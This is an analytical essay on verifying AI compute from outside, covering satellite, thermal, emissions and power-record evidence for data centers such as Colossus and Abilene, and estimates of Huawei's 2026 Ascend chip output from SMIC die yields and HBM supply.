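In October 2024, the developer Khazna announced it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the claim was true. Khazna also said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it announced the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows bare ground where part of the building should have been, and the steelwork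 was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but by any ordinary reading the announcement was about four months early. Khazna had meanwhile postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards at Ajman. Someone who saw it then would have had no particular reason to suspect a data center.

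The second site is Colossus, the data center that xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It has cooling towers, which have a few large fans each, and air-cooled chillers, which have many small ones. Epoch used this equipment to calculate a capacity of roughly 200 to 500 MW, which the Federation of American Scientists considers in line with the published expected capacity of 300 MW. The range is so wide that it would also have been in line with 250 or 450 MW.

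The substations gave a more precise result. Memphis's utility had published an annotated image that labeled one substation as supplying 8 MW and a planned one as supplying 150 MW. A later image showed a third substation about the same size as the planned one, so the analyst inferred another 150 MW. The utility had announced that it was building a substation to supply an additional 150 MW, which confirmed the inference. But the inference depended on the utility's label, and a rival state's grid operator is unlikely to provide one.

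Aerial photos from spring 2025 also showed xAI breaking its permit, with 35 gas turbines on site when it had permission for 15 temporary ones. The company started removing the extra turbines after public complaints. An image from October 2025 shows 12, within the limit of 15 permanent turbines that the authorities had approved by then. Turbines are large enough to count from orbit, so this kind of check would also work in a country that doesn't allow surveillance flights.

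### What Heim and Pilz doubted

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing behind AI, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. The number and type of chips at a site, and the amount of power it consumes, are hard to determine from a picture of its roof. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that satellite images can't show chips, but says they can still verify construction and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity.

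Heim and Pilz are still right that satellite images don't show which chips a data center uses. Every estimate of chip type above comes from sales figures, ownership estimates or company statements. Images taken before the roof goes on might help a little, because the layout of the foundations can suggest how many rows of racks the building will hold, but they wouldn't show what Huawei or Google later puts in the racks.

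The objection is now weaker for power, since outsiders can usually estimate how much power a building is able to use. They still can't tell from an ordinary photograph how much it is using, because visibly turning fans could be cooling a full building or a half-empty one. Thermal images may give a better estimate of actual use.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the observer wants to know. An error of a factor of two makes no difference to whether Horinger is a match for the far larger Colossus 2. But if a treaty limited every site to 100,000 H100e, Cottier and Bye's interval of 36,000 to 141,000 would be too wide to establish whether Huawei was complying.

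### Looking for unknown sites

All the sites so far had been in the news or in a public document before anyone measured them. Epoch AI has argued that large data centers are discoverable because their massive chillers are hard to hide. But the Federation of American Scientists thinks that even very large data centers may look too generic for analysts to identify without already knowing where they are.

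The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the difficulty of a search depends heavily on the size of the area. In Mississippi, the analysts had only one county to search and knew the company's buildings. In New Albany, Ohio, they were looking for a Meta data center in a single business park and found new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. Searching all of China for a building of unknown design is much harder. Cooling equipment is of limited help in narrowing the search. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an American survey in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower.

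Software could search satellite images for data centers. In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published an image classifier, a program that distinguishes pictures of data centers from pictures of other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, but acknowledge that this rests on a single analysis.

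"Reliably" is too strong. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many data centers above 10 MW were in the sample. If there were 20, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. They also don't give a false alarm rate, which matters even more in a search. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, 100 of which are data centers above 10 MW, and a classifier finds all 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,100 buildings, and about 99% of them would be something else. Analysts would then have to buy sharper images or look for documents to work through the list, which might be feasible for an intelligence agency.

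Epoch's database gives a rough idea of how much AI computing capacity is left to find. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that the database covered an estimated 15% of the capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44%, across 86 sites. The estimate for December 3, 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide, presumably because both the world total and each site's capacity are estimates.

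Most of the other 54% is probably not secret. Epoch AI starts with the largest sites and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Many sites under 100 MW are too small to have attracted its attention, though together they could hold a lot of chips. But a government could hide a large site in that remainder, and the coverage figure would be the same.

### Countries without public permits

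American permits give outsiders an unusual amount of information. A data center with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, and the application often lists the number and capacity of the generators, the address, the owner and how many buildings the company plans. Even in the United States, access varies by location. Epoch AI lists regulatory filings among its evidence for Omaha, but for Horinger it lists company disclosures instead.

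A lack of permits matters least when analysts are estimating what already exists. Khazna's steelwork and Huawei's cooling towers were visible without any paperwork. But without permits, analysts lose one way to check that they have identified equipment correctly, and the mistake at Fairwater showed that this check matters. It also isn't clear that the factor of 1.4 holds in China. Most of the sites in the database are American, so most of the cases behind that figure probably are too.

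Plans are a bigger problem, because an image can't show a building that nobody has started. One report suggests that the Horinger campus could grow to 50 buildings in a second phase, but Epoch AI lists this as unconfirmed. In much of the United States, a permit application would at least show whether the company was serious, though companies can still change their plans. Microsoft, for example, paused construction of Fairwater's second phase in January 2025. An observer without permits may learn of a new building only when site work begins. But Epoch estimates that buildings at Horinger take about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, which is decent warning for most purposes.

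## Heat and electricity use

In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed four of the Texas site's buildings as structurally complete and roofed, but not yet confirmed operational. Ordinary satellite images often can't show whether a finished building is operating, because its exterior changes very little when its computers start. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the only visible sign of continuing activity may be parked vehicles, which show only that staff are probably there. Heat and electricity use are better evidence of whether a building is running, but they are much weaker evidence of how hard it is running and almost useless for working out what its computers are doing.

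### What a thermal camera measures

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. Chips do no mechanical work, and the signals they send out carry almost no energy, so a building that draws 100 MW has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat. Measuring all of that heat would therefore give a close estimate of the building's electricity use.

A thermal camera captures only a small part of it. The camera records infrared radiation from surfaces, while most of a data center's heat leaves in moving air. Suppose a 100 MW site has 10,000 square meters of cooling equipment at 40°C and the surroundings are at 20°C. Radiation from a surface rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the equipment gives off at most this much extra:

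5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × (313⁴ − 293⁴) ≈ 126 watts per square meter

Over the whole area that comes to about 1.3 MW. The air carries away the other 99%, and the temperature of the equipment is a poor guide to how much that is, because:

heat removed = air flow × specific heat of air × temperature rise of the air

An operator who doubles the air flow can remove the same heat with half the temperature rise. The equipment would then look cooler, even though the computers were working just as hard.

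Evaporative cooling makes it harder to estimate a site's power use from a thermal image. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules, so a site could in principle remove 100 MW of heat by evaporating roughly 42 kilograms of water per second. The vapor would carry off the heat without the towers getting very warm. A cooling tower can therefore look cooler than an air-cooled chiller that is removing much less heat. To estimate megawatts from the image, an analyst would need to know the type of cooling, the air flow and the weather, and would ideally have an earlier image of the same equipment at a known load.

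Detecting heat from orbit also depends on image resolution. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) notes that the American satellite Landsat 8 takes thermal images with pixels 100 meters across and that clouds leave gaps in its coverage. A cooling unit 10 meters square fills 1% of such a pixel. If the unit is 20°C warmer than everything around it, the whole pixel looks only about 0.2°C warmer, which an analyst could easily attribute to sunshine on a roof. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has pixels as small as 3.5 meters across, so the same unit would cover about eight of them.

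### Thermal images of particular sites

SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, operates the HotSat-2 satellite. In December 2025, before HotSat-2 was in orbit, the company released an image with 3.5-meter resolution of what it called a major American data center, in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out by their heat, and the company says the image shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant.

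SatVu advertised the image as showing near-real-time activity, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* indicates that it was probably taken before its release date. The site is also a bitcoin mine, not an AI data center. It uses about 700 MW, more than twice the IT power that the cooling at Huawei's Horinger campus could support.

A satellite image of a Cuban oil refinery is a more relevant case for monitoring a rival state, although it does not involve computers. HotSat-2 photographed the refinery on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced that it was refining domestic crude, according to ISS Tracker's *SatVu zooms in on energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia*. SatVu presents the image as independent verification that the refinery had restarted. If so, the satellite detected a change in operations before the government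 disclosed it, though the two-day lead was short.

SynMax, an American company that sells data on energy projects, uses drones as well as satellites. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a drone flight over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, which the cloud company Nebius plans to build in six units of 50 MW each. An industry database listed the first unit as operational since October 2025 and the second since February 2026. On March 9, 2026, the second unit was still a steel frame with some wall panels. The first looked finished and had all its cooling equipment on the roof, but the thermal camera showed that the equipment was uniformly cold. An ordinary photograph of the first unit could easily have supported the database's false listing.

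SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that a drone found all the heat exchangers on the first two buildings at Abilene warm, and calls this "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" on a particular model of Nvidia chip. That claim is much too strong, because the heat shows only that something in the buildings was using a lot of electricity. The chip model came from an announcement by the site's developer, Crusoe. Builders also commonly test cooling systems with electric heaters before any servers arrive, and SynMax itself expects the first heat from the next two buildings to come from testing.

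The cold roof at Vineland is better evidence than the warm ones at Abilene. Running 50 MW of computers without warming any of the exchangers that cool them would be very hard, whereas warm exchangers could result from AI training, bitcoin mining or a test. A cold image would be weaker evidence at a site with evaporative towers. Abilene has none, because Crusoe's system recirculates its water and releases the heat through air-cooled chillers. This made Abilene an unusually favorable place to try the method.

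Both companies have a commercial interest in making thermal images look reliable. Their reports on these sites don't give an error rate or compare the heat with metered electricity use. SynMax's finding at Abilene matches Crusoe's statement that the site had opened, but SynMax already knew about the statement. The Federation of American Scientists, which doesn't sell images, left thermal imagery to future research. In a simple test, analysts could rank 20 buildings by activity from thermal images alone, and the operators could then disclose how much power each building had been using.

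Koopmanschap and Barten point out that states can keep drones and aircraft out of their airspace and are also the actors most likely to run large hidden facilities. SynMax could fly over New Jersey and Texas, but an American company could hardly do the same over Inner Mongolia. Outsiders monitoring China have to rely on satellites, whose images are less detailed than those taken from aircraft.

### Searching for data centers by their heat

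SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* reports that one of the company's high-resolution images covers 16 square kilometers. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so imaging the whole country just once would take around 600,000 cloud-free images. Such images are suitable for checking a site that analysts already suspect.

Free, coarse thermal data cover the whole world, and a recent study raises the possibility that they could reveal AI data centers. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite measurements of land temperature to estimate how much these sites warm their surroundings. Fortune (2026) reports that the study examined more than 6,000 data centers between 2004 and 2024 and found an average increase of about 2°C. If waste heat from the computers had caused this, an analyst could search for new sites by looking for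 warming land.

Exhaust heat almost certainly doesn't explain the warming measured around data centers. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, argues that sites of 10 to 20 MW give off too little heat, and that most of it rises in a plume instead of spreading over the ground. Concrete roofs and parking lots would be enough to produce the measured warming. The blogger Andy Masley calculates that exhaust heat could account for at most 3% of it.

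Simple arithmetic supports the critics. If a 20 MW site spread all its heat evenly over one square kilometer, that would be 20 watts per square meter, compared with up to about 1,000 from midday sunshine. Replacing a field with a dark roof changes how much sunshine the surface absorbs, which can easily have a larger effect than the site's heat. A new warehouse would warm the land in much the same way. Coarse thermal data can therefore reveal new construction, but ordinary images show it better.

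### Power lines, substations and turbines

Outsiders can see much of the equipment that delivers electricity to a data center, but not how much electricity is flowing through it. Transmission lines and transformers set an upper limit on a site's supply, but the owner may have built the connection for phases that won't open for years. Charles Reeves got within about 10% of a later estimate for a Soviet enrichment plant by working out what its power lines carried, but he had a diagram of the regional grid and knew which power stations fed the lines. The Federation of American Scientists notes that cables between a substation and a building can run underground, and that a nearby substation may serve a different customer.

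At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the substation's capacity was a good guide to electricity use. In May 2025, the substation, which the utility had labeled as 150 MW, was delivering 142 MW. The figures were close partly because xAI wanted all the power it could get. It had requested another 150 MW by then, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. A company with more grid capacity than its chips needed could have had an identical substation and used half as much power.

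Colossus 2, the much larger site nearby, gets its electricity from gas turbines at a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and medium-voltage lines carry it to the computers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests the company may have put the turbines across the state border to get faster approval. An analyst who counted only the generators beside the computers would have badly underestimated the supply to the site, which has 946 MW of IT power.

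Exhaust shows whether gas turbines are actually running. It contains nitrogen oxides, one of which, nitrogen dioxide, can be detected by satellite. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the contiguous United States every hour. Its pixels, 2 by 4.5 kilometers, are far too coarse to show a turbine, but average nitrogen dioxide within 10 kilometers of the Southaven plant was 50% higher in April to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025, before the turbines started. A neighboring power plant emitted too little to explain the increase, and the wind had weakened only slightly.

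To estimate the emissions, Gauld and colleagues rotated the hourly images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged them over two weeks. A plume too faint to see in one image can show up in the average because random noise mostly cancels out. They tested the method on seven American power plants that continuously measure their own exhaust. Its estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so they multiplied the Southaven figures by that factor.

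A plume was first detected in December 2025, at 530 kilograms an hour, plus or minus 220. After February 2026 the average was 870 kilograms an hour, plus or minus 165. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of installed turbines, which indicates that some of the turbines weren't running yet, something a count from a photograph would have missed. The result is also more trustworthy than the commercial thermal reports because the method was tested against metered plants.

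Emissions are harder to convert into megawatts. Gauld and colleagues give a rate of 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour for turbines without the catalytic equipment that removes nitrogen oxides. They divided the emissions by the turbines' full capacity, an average of about 934 MW, which assumes that every turbine ran at full power. If the turbines ran at half power, the true rate would be twice as high. An analyst who used the published rate to calculate Southaven's power output would therefore just get the installed capacity back.

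Catalytic equipment would also make the plume undetectable. The plant's permit for 41 permanent turbines, all with such equipment, allows about 47 kilograms an hour, which Gauld and colleagues say they could not have detected. They measured roughly 19 times as much because most of the turbines on site were temporary ones without the equipment. A rival state's plant would be visible only if its emissions were similarly high. If the state's data centers ran on grid power, the exhaust would come from power stations that also supply many other customers and are perhaps hundreds of kilometers away. Gauld and colleagues think satellites with global coverage could do similar work outside North America, but most of those pass over a place about once a day, which leaves far fewer images to average.

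Satellite images of lights at night are of little use for estimating a data center's power use. Its computers turn electricity into heat indoors, and its outdoor lamps may be no brighter than a warehouse's. Floodlights on formerly dark land could reveal a construction site, but not what is being built.

Utility records come closest to a direct measurement, since they show how much electricity each customer used and when, but a foreign observer doesn't normally have access to them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists power consumption monitoring among the ways to locate AI chips, but it describes a coalition whose members' own police and intelligence agencies would help with the search. Without an agreement, the observer would need a leak, a spy or a break-in to the utility's computers.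 Even complete records would omit a site that generated its own power off the grid.

### Loads that look like AI

If an intelligence agency obtained a country's utility records, a data center would appear as a large load that hardly changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, so searching for steady loads would exclude nearly all of them. But at 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100e, many other customers would still match.

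Many sites with a constant 10 MW load would be ordinary data centers, used for work such as storing photographs and email. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, with 70% confidence. That estimate is probably too low because it leaves out many private company sites and Chinese facilities, and the industry has grown a lot since then. A 10 MW site is small for the big cloud companies, whose American sites have an average capacity above 40 MW, according to *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026).

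Cryptocurrency mines are even harder to tell apart from AI sites, because they also run specialized chips around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW. Their heat is also similar, as the Rockdale image shows. Aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospitals and universities also run continuously.

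An analyst can use overhead images to rule out many other sites that use a lot of electricity. A smelter or a paper mill doesn't look much like a data center from above, and the cooling equipment at a 10 MW computing site is unusual for such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using power records together with images. Power records can also help when images fail, because a disguised building may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. But neither method would reliably distinguish an AI data center from another computing site of the same size, and a state could present a secret AI project as an ordinary cloud business without changing its electricity use.

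Searching for data centers by power use becomes hopeless below 10 MW. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and a load of that size would not stand out among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone.

### Power patterns of training and inference

Once an analyst knows that a site runs AI chips, fluctuations in its power use might show whether the chips are being used for training or inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results. They draw less power while they wait for one another, so the site's total power use rises and falls. Inference consists of many separate requests, so the fluctuations from individual chips mostly cancel out.

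The difference can be large. Suppose a 10 MW site has N chips and each one's power varies by a typical fraction s around its average. The site's total then varies by about:

s ÷ √N if the chips fluctuate independently

s if they fluctuate in step

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and each chip's power draw varies by 30%. If the chips vary independently, the site's total load varies by about 0.3%, or 30 kW. If they all vary in step, it varies by 30%, or 3 MW. Real sites fall in between, because training chips don't all pause at exactly the same moment, and demand for inference rises and falls with users' working hours.

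Breakdowns are another clue to whether a data center is training a model or running inference. In a training run that depends on every chip, one failure can stop all the others, while a server failure during inference affects only the requests on that server. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Based on their figures for a larger cluster, that many chips would draw roughly 25 MW with all their supporting equipment. A meter on the building would probably have shown a sudden drop at each interruption, lasting until the run restarted.

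An analyst with a fast power meter at the site could probably recognize one big training run if the operator didn't try to disguise it. Operators can smooth the load with batteries or with software that gives waiting chips pointless calculations. If several smaller runs happened at once, their swings in power use would partly cancel out, as those of separate inference requests do. In some training, the model writes huge numbers of answers and then learns from the best ones, so the chips spend much of the run doing inference.

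The fluctuations are much harder to detect from a distance. A thermal satellite image captures a single moment, while the fluctuations last seconds or minutes, and the coolant and metal in the cooling system smooth out the quickest ones before they reach the roof. The exhaust measurements at Southaven were averages over two weeks. Repeated thermal images by day and night could in principle reveal the daily cycle of inference, but the weather also follows a daily cycle and changes the equipment's temperature. Some of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review avoid these problems by measuring power inside the data center.

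## Estimating China's domestic AI chip output

Analysts estimate how many AI chips a country is making by studying its chip factories and their suppliers, because heat and electricity use can show that a data center is busy but not how many chips are being made. The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, which expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with a combined computing capacity equal to that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of the capacity Epoch expects Nvidia to ship. Huawei is almost certainly far behind Nvidia, but the number of chips it makes is much less certain. Published estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000.

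### The scarcest component

An Ascend chip needs logic dies, which do the calculations, and memory, which supplies them with data. Advanced packaging joins the two into one working chip. A shortage at any stage limits the number of finished chips, however much the other stages produce:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of these three numbers:

- good logic dies ÷ dies per chip
- memory units ÷ memory units per chip
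- packages that the assembly lines can start

In September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) forecast that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would make enough dies that year for about 1 million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million older 910Bs. But it forecast only 805,000 finished chips, because Huawei didn't have enough memory. An estimate based on dies alone would therefore have been far too high.

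Stockpiles make the calculation harder because they let a company finish more chips than its current suppliers could support. A company can also redesign a chip to need less of whatever is scarce. Huawei has done both, so analysts calculate the limit for each type of chip separately and add up the results.

| Stage | Main outside evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Toolmakers' sales, factory construction, teardowns of chips | The same factories make phone chips |
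| Memory | Factory capacity, samples sent to customers, distributors' revenue | Yields come from anonymous sources |
| Packaging | Plant announcements, orders for bonding machines | Total capacity is unknown |

### Logic dies

SMIC prints dies on silicon wafers 300 mm across. Lithography machines project the circuit patterns onto each wafer, and export controls keep the most advanced machines out of China. SMIC therefore uses an older type, which has to print the finest layers in several passes. The extra passes slow production and create more chances for defects.

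Sales of chipmaking tools give a rough idea of how fast China is adding capacity. Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on such tools in 2024, after spending almost nothing in 2022. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China had been shrinking by about 3% a year since mid-2024, while those of the top five Chinese toolmakers grew by 36% a year. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the market, but an analyst who followed only their accounts would see a slight decline and could miss a lot of new capacity. Chinese toolmakers' accounts may not give a full picture either, because SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, isn't listed on a stock exchange.

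Tool sales also don't show which chips a factory makes. To estimate how many AI chips SMIC could supply, an analyst needs the size of the die. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. With d for the wafer's diameter and A for the die's area, a common approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

To estimate the number of complete dies on a wafer, divide the wafer's area by the die's area and subtract the incomplete dies around the edge. For the Ascend 950, this gives about 143 dies (177 − 33, with both terms rounded).

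Many of them won't work. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies without any defect is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Epoch AI illustrates how die size affects yield with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which has an area of 137 mm². If 70% of Kirin dies work, SMIC's process has about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At the same defect density, a much smaller share of larger dies would work.

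| Chip | Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |

The 70% yield is an assumption. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put SMIC's reported yield below 50%, compared with 90% for TSMC on comparable technology, but a yield figure means little without the die size.

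The table also suggests why Huawei's new chip is weaker than its old one. An Ascend 950 provides about 0.5 H100e and a 910C about 0.76. Both chips have two dies, and at this defect density a wafer yields enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs, so SMIC gets more than twice as much computing capacity from each wafer by making the weaker chip. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, takes the drop in performance as a possible sign that Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful chips in quantity, which may well also be true.

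Epoch's 2026 total includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million good dies. If 20% of packages fail, SMIC has to supply about 2.7 million. At 50 good dies per wafer, that takes roughly 53,000 wafers, or 4,400 a month.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity conflict. Patel and colleagues give what they call a conservative estimate of 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's 4,400 wafers a month would be only 7% of the 2026 figure. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that SMIC hopes to increase capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It also puts 2025 capacity for a much broader class of chips at 30,000 to 50,000 a month, which makes 45,000 for the most advanced ones look high.

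With only 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would have much less to spare. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. Making 50 million Kirin chips a year would take about 13,000 wafers a month, and the Ascends would bring the total to more than 17,000. If the defect density were twice as high, the Ascends alone would need 12,500. So analysts are probably right that logic dies didn't limit Huawei in 2026, but this conclusion depends on a capacity figure that differs by a factor of three between sources.

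Goujon and colleagues estimate that SMIC and Huawei could make enough logic dies for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 if they used a quarter of their advanced capacity and yields were poor. With half the capacity and a 50% yield, they could make enough for more than 6 million. If the dies are the size of the Ascend 950's, the 6 million estimate implies a total advanced capacity of about 28,000 wafers a month, roughly a third of what Patel and colleagues forecast for the same year.

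### Huawei's memory supply in 2026

Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is essentially a list of the memory Huawei could get. The last column multiplies the number of chips of each type by that type's capacity.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
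| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 H100e |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 327,000 H100e |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 H100e |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 H100e |

The chips total 1.5 million, and their combined computing capacity is slightly less than Epoch's median of 880,000 H100e. Nvidia is expected to produce 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e. Its lead is larger in computing capacity than in chip count because each of its chips is much faster.

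**The stockpile.** Washington announced controls on HBM exports in December 2024 and gave suppliers until the end of the month to comply. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in the interval, according to Patel and colleagues, who estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in all. Epoch assumes that 80% went to Huawei and subtracts what Huawei had used by the end of 2025. A 910B takes four stacks and a 910C takes eight:

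Huawei's share: 13 million × 80% = 10.4 million stacks

used: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 80% packaging yield = 7.6 million stacks

left for 2026: 2.8 million stacks ÷ 8 × 80% packaging yield = 280,000 chips

Epoch then adds 150,000 chips because HBM smuggled in 2025 would have left more of the stockpile unused. The remainder is a fairly small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it would have had enough left for only 150,000 chips.

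Epoch reasonably calls its estimate of smuggled HBM "highly speculative". The estimate relies on the monthly accounts of CoAsia and Faraday, two companies that allegedly sold restricted Samsung memory to China. Epoch treats their revenue above a normal level as smuggling and converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte. Sources told Reuters that HBM can cost several times the usual price through unofficial channels. If smugglers charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory. Other business could also explain some of the extra revenue, and the method would miss smugglers who don't publish accounts.

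CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the main supplier of Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis expects it to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. If production rises evenly and a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, only about 90,000 to 110,000 wafers reach finished chips in 2026, compared with the 360,000 that CXMT would produce in a year at a steady 30,000 a month. Epoch says accounting for the gradual increase and the delay cuts its estimate of chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

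### New evidence on CXMT's HBM

Even with those adjustments, 240,000 chips now looks optimistic. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Each Ascend 950DT has four HBM stacks, so 240,000 chips would need 960,000 working stacks, which would surely count as volume production. Epoch also includes some HBM from XMC, a smaller company whose production line has been under construction since early 2024 and has no confirmed output.

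Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites two unnamed people who said CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E, the memory generation most of the world's AI chips now use, to several Chinese chip designers. Only 20% to 30% of the output met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In tests, the memory performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. One of the people expected limited production to start within two months, too late for much of the memory to reach finished chips in 2026.

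CXMT could still have made more of the older HBM3, which would be good enough for the 950DT. But in November 2025, ZDNet Korea's *中 CXMT, 韓 HBM3 추격 나서...내년 'MR-MUF' 방식 양산* cited an executive at the chip analysis firm TechInsights, who said CXMT would struggle to reach a 40% yield on HBM3 by mid-2026 and would probably start volume production only around the end of that year. His forecast has held up well so far. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a claim that CXMT was already mass-producing the older HBM2. Two years later there is still no sign that CXMT is making HBM in volume, so reports that production has begun deserve some skepticism.

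CXMT's ordinary memory business is a poor guide to its HBM output. The company earned 9% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Morgan Stanley thinks its capacity could reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028. In 2025, Patel and colleagues didn't expect it to reach about that level until 2030. An observer can follow this growth through new factories and company accounts, but neither shows how much of the capacity CXMT will devote to HBM. The prospectus for its stock market listing doesn't include an HBM project.

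### The memory in the Ascend 950PR

Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch's estimate are 950PRs, and sources disagree about what memory they contain. Huawei calls it HBM of its own design. CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США. Huawei выпустила новый ИИ-чип* (2026) repeats that description, as does Tom's Hardware. Epoch thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. An apparent photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

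The published specifications support Epoch. Epoch lists the chip with 128 GB of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, while CNews gives 112 GB and 1.4 terabytes per second for the Huawei card that uses the chip. Both figures are exactly one eighth lower, as they would be if the chip had eight memory modules and one was switched off. Each module would then supply 0.2 terabytes per second, half as much as each HBM stack in the 910C and less than even slow HBM2. That would be unusually slow for HBM, though it doesn't prove that the modules are something else.

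The estimate depends heavily on which type of memory the 950PR uses. If the chip needed true HBM, Huawei could hardly get enough for 750,000 of them from Chinese suppliers. With memory like LPDDR, the supply is probably sufficient, but the chip is worse at tasks that move a lot of data. Huawei markets it for the first stage of inference, in which the chip reads the user's prompt, because that stage needs a lot of calculation but comparatively little memory bandwidth.

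### Packaging

In most leading AI chips, the logic dies and HBM sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense wiring that connects them. If the assembly fails, the manufacturer can lose all of these parts. A 910C has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. If a factory attached each of these ten parts successfully 98% of the time, about 82% of the packages would work. A 950DT has only six such parts, so about 89% would work at the same success rate. Epoch assumes an 80% packaging yield when it estimates how much of the stockpile Huawei has used, but there is little public evidence to check that assumption.

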